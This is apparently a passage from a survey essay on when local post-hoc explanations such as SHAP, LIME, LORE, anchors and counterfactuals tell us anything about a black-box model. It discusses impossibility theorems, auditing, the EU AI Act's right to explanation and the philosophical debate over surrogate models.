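| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or a line with tiny, steep wiggles | Linear, or a function with limited slope and curvature |
| SHAP values | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision exactly 1 | – | A tree of any depth |
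| One input with the opposite decision | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
| The nearest input with the opposite decision | – | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The results for trees of limited depth require enough test inputs, and the result for perfect anchors requires some coverage.

The bottom row differs from the one above it because the nearest counterfactual guarantees that every input closer to x gets the same decision as x. Practical algorithms search for a close input with the opposite decision, but the one they find may not be the closest.

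### Conditions that make explanations informative

One remedy is to know more about f. Suppose its gradient can't change by more than β per unit of distance. An inequality in the gradient proof then limits how far f can stray from a straight line:

|f(y) − f(x) − ∇f(x) · (y − x)| ≤ (β/2) · ‖y − x‖²

In the one-input example, f(0) is 0 and the slope there is 1. If β is 0.1, then f(3) must be between 2.55 and 3.45, which rules out the model that returns −1 there. A limit on the slope alone isn't enough, because the function could still turn sharply right next to 0.

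The other remedy is to add a guarantee to the explanation. For example, the provider could state how much the gradient changes within a given distance of x. This guarantee makes the gradient informative for functions with limited slope.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) illustrates this with a loan example. Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She will probably assume that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, and that it applies to similar applicants. If the model's decision boundary is complicated, all three assumptions can be false even though the counterfactual is correct.

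Their explanation card lists which of them hold. In an example from German credit data, the advice is for the applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice stays valid for any larger amount, as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing doesn't matter, but a change of job could alter the decision. The same advice applies to similar applicants under 26.5 who have no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings.

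These statements are much more useful than a bare counterfactual, but they are harder to produce. The classifier in the example is a decision tree, whose branches show exactly where its decisions change. If the provider can only query f and the features are continuous, no number of queries can rule out a small exception between the queried points. To rule one out, the provider needs access to the model's internals or a known limit on how quickly its output changes.

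### How far the results apply to LIME and LORE

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* has no separate theorem for LIME, which it treats as an approximate gradient. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) give some support for this in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, where they show that eight methods, including LIME, SHAP's kernel version and plain gradients, all approximate f locally and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. But the neighbourhood matters a great deal. For tabular data, LIME's default weights compare averages over whole bins, which is very different from measuring the slope at x.

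The paper doesn't analyse LORE by name either. Its results may also apply to LORE, because LORE's decision rule resembles an anchor and its counterfactual instances resemble ordinary counterfactuals. But a LORE rule is certain to hold only for the tree, so it lacks the guarantee that makes a perfect anchor informative.

A simpler argument extends the negative result to both methods. If the random draws are fixed, LIME's explanation for tabular data depends on f only through its outputs on 5,000 samples, and LORE's depends on f only through its outputs on at most 11,000 queries. Any function that gives the same outputs on those inputs gets the same explanation. If the features are continuous, a differentiable function can match all those outputs and still take any values at n other inputs. Both methods are therefore uninformative, by the paper's definition, if f could be any differentiable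 function.

But LIME draws its samples at random, which makes them stronger evidence than the argument implies. We can learn little from a poll of 5,000 random voters about how any one other voter will vote, but a lot about the average. LIME's weights are likewise good evidence about averages. Suppose f is a probability, the kernel is very wide, and the applicant's age bin has a weight of 0.2. Then, apart from sampling noise, changing the age must affect the output for at least a fifth of the sampled combinations of the other features, however complex f is. No single difference can exceed 1, so if fewer combinations were affected, the average difference couldn't be as large as 0.2.

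The definition doesn't count such knowledge, because a function can fit labels at any finite number of inputs while barely changing its average. So the paper overstates its result, at least for LIME, when it concludes that "one cannot deduce any tangible information" unless f is simple or the explanation is stable. A developer who wants to know whether the model uses patient ID numbers can learn that from an average. An average is less useful to the loan applicant, who wants to know what f will do with one particular changed application. The polling argument also applies less well to LORE, because its search chooses inputs according to f's decisions, so they aren't a random sample of a fixed population.

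### Opposite behaviour with the same attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a different result for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to f(x) minus a baseline, such as f's average output. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the attributions for each model added together.

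The theorem shows that we can choose how f responds to a feature near x, separately choose almost any attribution for that feature, and some model will have both. This is stronger than the claim that some models share an attribution, which is obvious because an attribution is only a summary. For example, suppose a model has one feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The functions f(z) = z and f(z) = 1 − z both return 0.5 at z = 0.5, which is also their average output, so SHAP gives the feature an attribution of zero in both cases. But increasing the feature raises one output and lowers the other, so the attribution is no better than guessing for deciding which way to change the feature.

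A sufficiently local gradient would distinguish these two functions. LIME might too. The theorem doesn't directly cover LIME because the method isn't complete. Its weights are linear in f, but they account for g(x) rather than f(x).

Because SHAP covers more of the model's behaviour, it also includes behaviour that is irrelevant to the case. In Amoukou and Brunel's six-variable model, the output depends on X₃ and X₄ only if X₆ is positive. Take a case where X₆ is negative and X₃ is 0.8. In half of the orders that SHAP averages over, X₃ comes before X₆, so SHAP treats X₆ as unknown and X₃ has an even chance of mattering. SHAP therefore gives X₃ a value of ½ × ½ × 0.8 = 0.2, although the output for this case doesn't depend on X₃.

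*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) summarises the result of Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that linear models can't capture functions with many linear pieces. It argues that attributions also fail for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features together. Exclusive-or shows why groups can help. If its four possible inputs are weighted equally, a linear surrogate gives both features a weight of zero, because each raises the output when the other is 0 and lowers it when the other is 1, even though the two together determine the output completely.

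### Checking explanations from outside

So far we have assumed that whoever produces the explanation is honest. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether outsiders could detect a company that makes up its explanations. They describe a local explanation as a region R around x and a simple classifier g that is supposed to match f inside R. The local loss is the share of real cases in R on which g and f disagree. The auditor chooses an acceptable level of loss and wants to estimate how many explanations exceed it.

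In this framework, the auditor can't send new inputs to the model and has only a random set of cases, with f's decision and the explanation for each. This is roughly what a group of applicants would have if they pooled their letters from the bank. They can test an explanation only if other applicants in the group fall inside its region.

With many features, other applicants rarely fall inside a given person's region. Suppose the region limits each of ten independent features to a range that contains a quarter of applicants. Only one applicant in 4¹⁰, or about a million, falls inside it. If 100,000 people pooled their letters, any one person's region would contain only about 0.1 of the others on average. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor needs more cases as the regions shrink, and that auditing is possible if the regions are reasonably large.

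A provider could get a perfect score by shrinking R until it contained only x, but the explanation would then be worthless. Passing the audit also doesn't prove that an explanation is honest, because one that matches f locally can still mislead people in other ways. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard a low loss as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

LIME makes this kind of audit harder still because its output doesn't include a region, so the bank would also have to disclose the kernel and the sampling method. The audit would be much easier for an auditor allowed to query f, who could generate as many inputs in the region as needed and compare the outputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that in high-dimensional settings, a third-party auditor needs more access to the model than users have.

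### Can many explanations pin down the model?

One reply to these results is that people can use more than one explanation. If f is smooth, explanations at many points should constrain it far more than a single explanation does. SP-LIME's selection of predictions to explain relies on a similar assumption.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* claims that any number of uninformative explanations are still uninformative together. This is true for gradients of arbitrary differentiable functions, because we can repeat the proof with a small ball around each explained point. The paper doesn't prove it for explanations in general, and it isn't true of information in general. For example, if you add two random digits and keep only the last digit of the sum, you can't infer anything about the result from either digit alone, but you can work it out from both. The paper also suggests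 that many slightly informative explanations could eventually show whether a model uses discriminatory features.

If we know how smooth f is, the reply works well when there are few features. Suppose β is 0.1 and we want to know f to within 0.05. The inequality above guarantees this up to a distance of 1 from each explained point. If there is one feature with a range of 10, five gradients cover the whole range. With ten such features, we would need at least 3.9 billion gradients, because a ball of radius 1 has a volume of about 2.55 and the whole space has a volume of 10¹⁰.

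That figure is for covering every possible input, but real applicants occupy only a small part of the space. A typical model is probably also better behaved than the worst function with the same β, so a few hundred explanations might describe f well for ordinary applicants. We would still have to test that description on new cases, and we would need to get the value of β from something other than the explanations.

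### The right to an explanation under the EU AI Act

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* expresses strong doubt that current local explanations are suitable for high-risk uses of AI, including under the EU's AI Act. Günther and colleagues add that Article 86 gives a refused loan applicant a right to clear and meaningful explanations in certain circumstances.

That is a fair description of Article 86, which covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system, here the bank, must then explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

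This doesn't require the bank to reveal the whole function f or the model's internal structure, so the mathematical results don't show that a local explanation breaks the law. But they give the applicant a reason to ask what the bank has checked. A tested rule with a stated range of validity would be a better account of the main elements of her decision than a LORE rule that is true of the tree but false of f, which would be a poor one. Günther and colleagues argue that explanation cards could help providers meet some of the Act's requirements.

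The Act's general starting date was August 2, 2026. Amendments have moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main requirements for those systems, so the postponement alone doesn't settle whether an applicant can already rely on Article 86.

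## The philosophical dispute over surrogate explanations

Some critics argue that a surrogate only rationalises a black box's outputs. A rationalisation is a plausible reason for a decision, but not the actual reason. If a loan officer refuses an applicant because she is young but tells his manager that her income was too low, he has rationalised the refusal, even if her income is low.

The objection has four steps:

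1. A surrogate reaches its outputs by a different algorithm from the black box's.
2. Its outputs sometimes differ from the black box's.
3. A surrogate with both of these faults probably can't give us much understanding of the black box.
4. So surrogates probably don't give us much understanding of black boxes.

Babic and colleagues argued in 2021 that surrogate explanations are unlikely to help us understand a model's inner workings, but that they leave us with the false impression that we do. They called this "ersatz understanding".

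The argument is about step 3, since hardly anyone disputes steps 1 and 2. A surrogate could give the same output as f on every input but compute it differently, as the two exclusive-or programs do. Better fidelity would therefore remove only the second fault.

### Rudin's argument

The best-known critic, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model completely, it would equal the model, and we could use the explanation instead.

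This is a good argument against a surrogate for the whole model, such as TREPAN's tree, but not against a local one. The earlier example model returns x for inputs up to 1 and 2 − x above that. It is a straight line around x = 0, so a linear surrogate can match it exactly there, but we would still need the model for inputs above 1. The problem with LIME is that its output doesn't include the limits of the region where its explanation holds.

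In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) conjecture informally that a function with useful local explanations at every input must already be simple. This would lend some support to Rudin's argument, but they have proved versions of it only for particular methods and classes of function.

Rudin also argues that if an explanation model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, so we can trust neither the explanations nor the black box. That conclusion is hasty, because the bank can check whether our applicant is in that tenth by comparing g(x) with f(x). But more than a tenth of the explanations could be wrong, since a surrogate can reach the same decision as the black box for different reasons.

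Rudin's example of wrong reasons is an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. If COMPAS scores follow a curve in age, a straight line can't reproduce it, and the race term in the linear model may account for some of the difference. Rudin would rather call such models "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

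LIME is less prone to this mistake. ProPublica used real defendants, whose race is correlated with their age and record, whereas LIME draws each feature separately for tabular data, so a feature that f ignores gets a weight near zero. LORE has no such guarantee, because its search selects inputs by f's decisions, and a feature that f ignores may differ between the two groups by chance. "Summary of predictions" is still a fair description of a LIME weight, but the predictions come from an experiment on f, not from a survey of past cases.

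Even a correct explanation can leave out too much. Rudin shows two nearly identical heat maps of the same photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". LIME can do somewhat better, because its weights have signs and it fits a separate surrogate to each class, but a highlighted patch still doesn't show what the network does with it.

### Interpretable models as the alternative

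Rudin's remedy is to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. One of her examples, built by an algorithm called CORELS, predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these conditions holds:

- He is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this model's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin points out that if people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, about 73% will. A local explanation would reveal a typing error only if it listed the mistyped entry.

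She expects simple models to do well in many fields because many different models usually fit a finite data set with nearly equal accuracy. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains an interpretable model. The example closest to our loan applicant is a 2018 competition in which FICO, a credit-scoring company, told entrants to build a black box that predicts defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well, and one of them won a prize.

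Rudin considers a rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would make companies report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. She grants that some applications might need a black box, although she had not found a high-stakes application that did. She also grants that interpretable models take more work and expertise, and that explanations can reveal faults. She thinks an explanation would have exposed a network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images. But she denies that adding an explanation makes a black box acceptable when an interpretable model would do.

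For the bank, this is the strongest argument in the dispute, because it holds even if surrogates do explain. If a readable scoring rule is just as accurate, the bank doesn't need LIME. But Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tabular data with meaningful features. For images, she describes a network that compares parts of a picture with learned examples and is about as accurate as the networks it is based on. She gives no comparable example for large language models, which became common later.

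### Surrogates as idealised models

The philosopher Will Fleisher replied to the rationalisation objection in 2022. He accepts steps 1 and 2 but rejects step 3, because scientific models have the same two faults and still help us understand things.

One of his examples is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its amount n and temperature T, with R a constant. The model behind it assumes that molecules take up almost no space and don't attract each other. No real molecules are like that, and the law's predictions are slightly off. Another example is a model of why vampire bats share blood with bats that failed to feed. It assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which removes chance effects that would hide the long-run benefit of sharing.

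Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. Fleisher finds three benefits in them and claims each for LIME:

- They make a model simple enough to understand, as LIME does with its weighted sum.
- They mark what makes no difference. The gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, and LIME greys out the patches that don't matter.
- They isolate the pattern we care about. For LIME, Fleisher says, this is the effect of small changes, which an applicant is more likely to be able to make.

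On his account, understanding comes in degrees. A person understands a decision to some extent if she has and can use information about what the output depends on. An applicant who learns that a slightly higher income would have got her the loan has some understanding of the refusal, even if she knows nothing about neural networks.

Fleisher concludes that surrogates do not fail in principle, but he grants that many current uses may lack support, because methods disagree with each other and people can build models that fool them. In a follow-up talk, *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization* (2023), he called this disagreement one of the biggest problems for these methods.

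The second and third benefits don't fit LIME very well in practice. A physicist who sets the attraction to zero knows that the zero is false and why it does little harm, but a reader of a LIME explanation can't tell whether a zero means that f ignores the feature, that the limit of K features left it out, or that its effects cancelled. LIME's default settings for tables also don't keep it to small changes. Fleisher's defence would be much better suited to a version that samples close to x.

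The comparison with gases also wrongly implies that surrogates describe f's parts. Robert Boyle published the relation between a gas's pressure and volume in 1662, long before the molecular model explained it by what the parts of a gas do. Like Boyle's measured relation, a LIME surrogate describes how f's output responds to its inputs and includes nothing about f's parts. Fleisher's reply therefore succeeds for f's behaviour, where a false but simple description can give real understanding, but it doesn't answer the complaint that surrogates leave us ignorant of f's inner workings.

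### Knowing where a surrogate fails

Physicists know that the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressures and low temperatures. They also know why, and they can estimate the error with the van der Waals equation. A LIME user gets R² and g(x), neither of which shows where the surrogate stops being accurate. The gas law has also been tested many times on many gases, whereas LIME fits a new surrogate for each instance, and usually nobody tests it again. Good average fidelity for the method doesn't show that a particular surrogate is good.

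But the LIME user has an advantage over most scientists, because she can experiment on f easily and as often as she likes. She can choose the kinds of applicant she cares about, run f on them, and record where g's output differs from f's. She can't test every input, but physicists can't test every case either. So the analogy with science is sound for a surrogate that someone has tested over a stated range, but not for the list of weights that the library returns.

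Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, had already compared surrogates with scientific models of limited domain. Their example is Newtonian physics, which is good enough for most engineering but not for GPS satellites, which need corrections from general relativity. They borrow a scheme from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who sorted a model's properties into those that match the real thing, those that don't, and those for which nobody knows. For our applicant's LORE tree, the three groups might include the following:

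- **Match:** f, like the tree, refuses nearly all the sampled neighbours who meet the decision rule.
- **Mismatch:** The tree tests one feature at a time, but f is a neural network that combines them all.
- **Unknown:** The tree refuses the 19-year-old who wants 500,000, but f may not.

LORE's output doesn't sort its claims in this way, so the applicant has no reason to trust the first more than the third. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that people need to know where a surrogate is reliable, where it fails and where its behaviour is uncertain. They grant that experts who know these limits can use a surrogate to answer their own what-if questions, but doubt that it is reliable or useful for the people whom the decisions affect.

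In *SIDEs*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2024) tests the idealisation defence. She agrees with Fleisher that science doesn't demand strict truth, but argues that a method needs further evaluation before it can be defended this way. She wants that evaluation to separate real idealisations from deceptive distortions. Her qualitative analysis finds that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations are subject to what she calls idealisation failure, for which she suggests remedies. LIME is a feature-importance method, and LORE's counterfactual rules are close to counterfactual explanations.

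Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, distinguishes intentional deception from unintentional deception, which can come from the limits of a method. An honest bank could deceive people unintentionally by giving them an untested LORE rule that turns out to be false of f. A bank that chose its explanation method to hide an embarrassing feature would be deceiving them intentionally.

### LIME and LORE in Creel's scheme

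People also disagree about surrogates because they want different kinds of transparency. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates three things that we can know about a program:

- **Functional transparency** is knowing which algorithm the program carries out.
- **Structural transparency** is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- **Run transparency** is knowing what happened in one particular run, including the hardware and the data.

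Having one doesn't guarantee the others. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were supposed to compute, but they still found coding errors when they implemented the same model in both and compared the results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in telescopes carried by balloons and corrupt the data, which nobody could discover by reading the code.

Creel classes LIME as giving a type of functional transparency, limited to one decision, and no structural or run transparency. But she writes that the program doesn't decide in the way LIME's list implies, and later that LIME wraps an "ersatz explanation" around the program's true functioning. It is hard to see how such an explanation could show which algorithm the program uses, as functional transparency requires.

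LIME and LORE fit better one level above Creel's three kinds of transparency, at the level of the function the model computes. Creel separates the algorithm from the code because different code can carry out the same algorithm. Different algorithms can likewise compute the same function, and LIME and LORE can't distinguish between them. The two methods give us partial knowledge of that function, namely which outputs go with which inputs near x.

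Creel notes that her functional and run transparency resemble the second and third of the levels at which the vision scientist David Marr analysed information processing. Marr's first level concerns what a system computes and why, and LIME and LORE describe part of what it computes.

Creel could reply that we learn something about the algorithm by knowing the function. If changing only the applicant's age changes the output, the algorithm must use her age at some point. That is true, and it may be what she means when she credits LIME with revealing parts of the algorithm. But we still don't know how the algorithm uses age, which is most of what distinguishes one algorithm from another. LORE's rules are particularly easy to misread because they come from a decision tree, which is itself an algorithm. A reader may think the bank's model first checks the applicant's age and then her job.

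Neither method provides run transparency, because each explains a single prediction without examining the run that produced it. Suppose a memory fault caused the bank's computer to refuse our applicant. A new run on her application would probably return "grant", and LIME would then explain a decision that the bank never gave her. The mismatch between the refusal and the new result would at least show that something had gone wrong.

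Creel thinks LIME can be useful without revealing a system's steps. A doctor could do nothing with a record of every calculation in a diagnostic network. But if LIME listed toe injuries as an important sign of short-sightedness, the doctor would know that the network had learned something strange.

### When explaining a prediction is enough

Some people need to know only what an output depended on. According to research on everyday explanation that Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on, people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another and expect to hear one or two selected causes. "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" answers such a question. If the bank runs its model on the changed application and gets "grant", the statement is true of f. The rationalisation objection doesn't apply, because the statement makes no claim about f's algorithm and involves no approximation.

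This can be enough to contest a decision. Suppose our applicant has a job, but the bank's record lists none. LORE's decision rule contains the condition "job = none", so she can send the bank her employment contract and ask it to run the model again. She doesn't need to know anything about a network's layers to do this.

A local explanation isn't enough to settle whether a bank was justified in refusing someone a loan. That depends on whether people like her default more often, how the model treats other applicants, and whether the bank may use the features the explanation cites. Mittelstadt and colleagues also warn that whoever gives the explanation can discourage a challenge by choosing what to mention. For example, citing a postcode sounds more acceptable than citing the legally protected feature it stands in for. Fleisher adds that if the bank owes the applicant its reasons, it hasn't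 given them when it blames her income but something else drove the decision.

Rudin argues that counterfactuals aren't enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because they don't help people combine the output with information that the model lacks. COMPAS doesn't consider the seriousness of the current crime, so a judge has to allow for it separately, and many judges may not know that COMPAS leaves it out. A LIME explanation of a COMPAS score wouldn't tell them, because LIME gives weights only to features that the model receives.

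### The link between the model and the world

Scientists often use a model only as a means to understand something else, such as a disease or a climate. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that their understanding is limited by link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models, rather than by the model's complexity. In later work, she describes opacity as largely an external problem, because the high-level features a model relies on matter more than the details of how it works inside.

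On this view, LIME has a reasonable use because it is designed to report high-level features. In the pneumonia example, a LIME weight could have drawn attention to asthma, and doctors could then have connected it to faster treatment. Studying individual units in the network would have added little.

But Sullivan's question is different from our applicant's. Good evidence that younger borrowers default more often would help the bank understand its customers, without telling the applicant whether her own age affected the output. Sullivan's view also depends on how much understanding requires. If understanding a disease means being able to explain it, evidence that a model tracks the disease may not be enough while nobody can say how the model connects symptoms to diagnosis.

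Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, treats the black box itself as a highly idealised toy model of the world. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, proposes treating such models as phenomenological instead, meaning that they describe a regularity without deriving it from a mechanism. On either view, someone who uses LIME to learn about the world needs a link from the surrogate to f and another from f to the world, and Fleisher's defence covers only the first.

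Koskinen claims that explanation methods can't provide public reasons that justify an opaque system's outputs. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues that they can, and that some uncertainty is inevitable even in science done entirely by people, since any conclusion drawn from limited evidence might be wrong. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands certainty, but it doesn't show that a particular surrogate meets the ordinary standards of science, which include testing a claim before relying on it.

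Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that when a wrong claim risks more harm, we need stronger evidence linking the model to the world and more transparency inside the model. This brings her much closer to Rudin on parole and medical decisions. But Sullivan's standard depends on the stakes, whereas Rudin would have the court or hospital start with a model that people can read.
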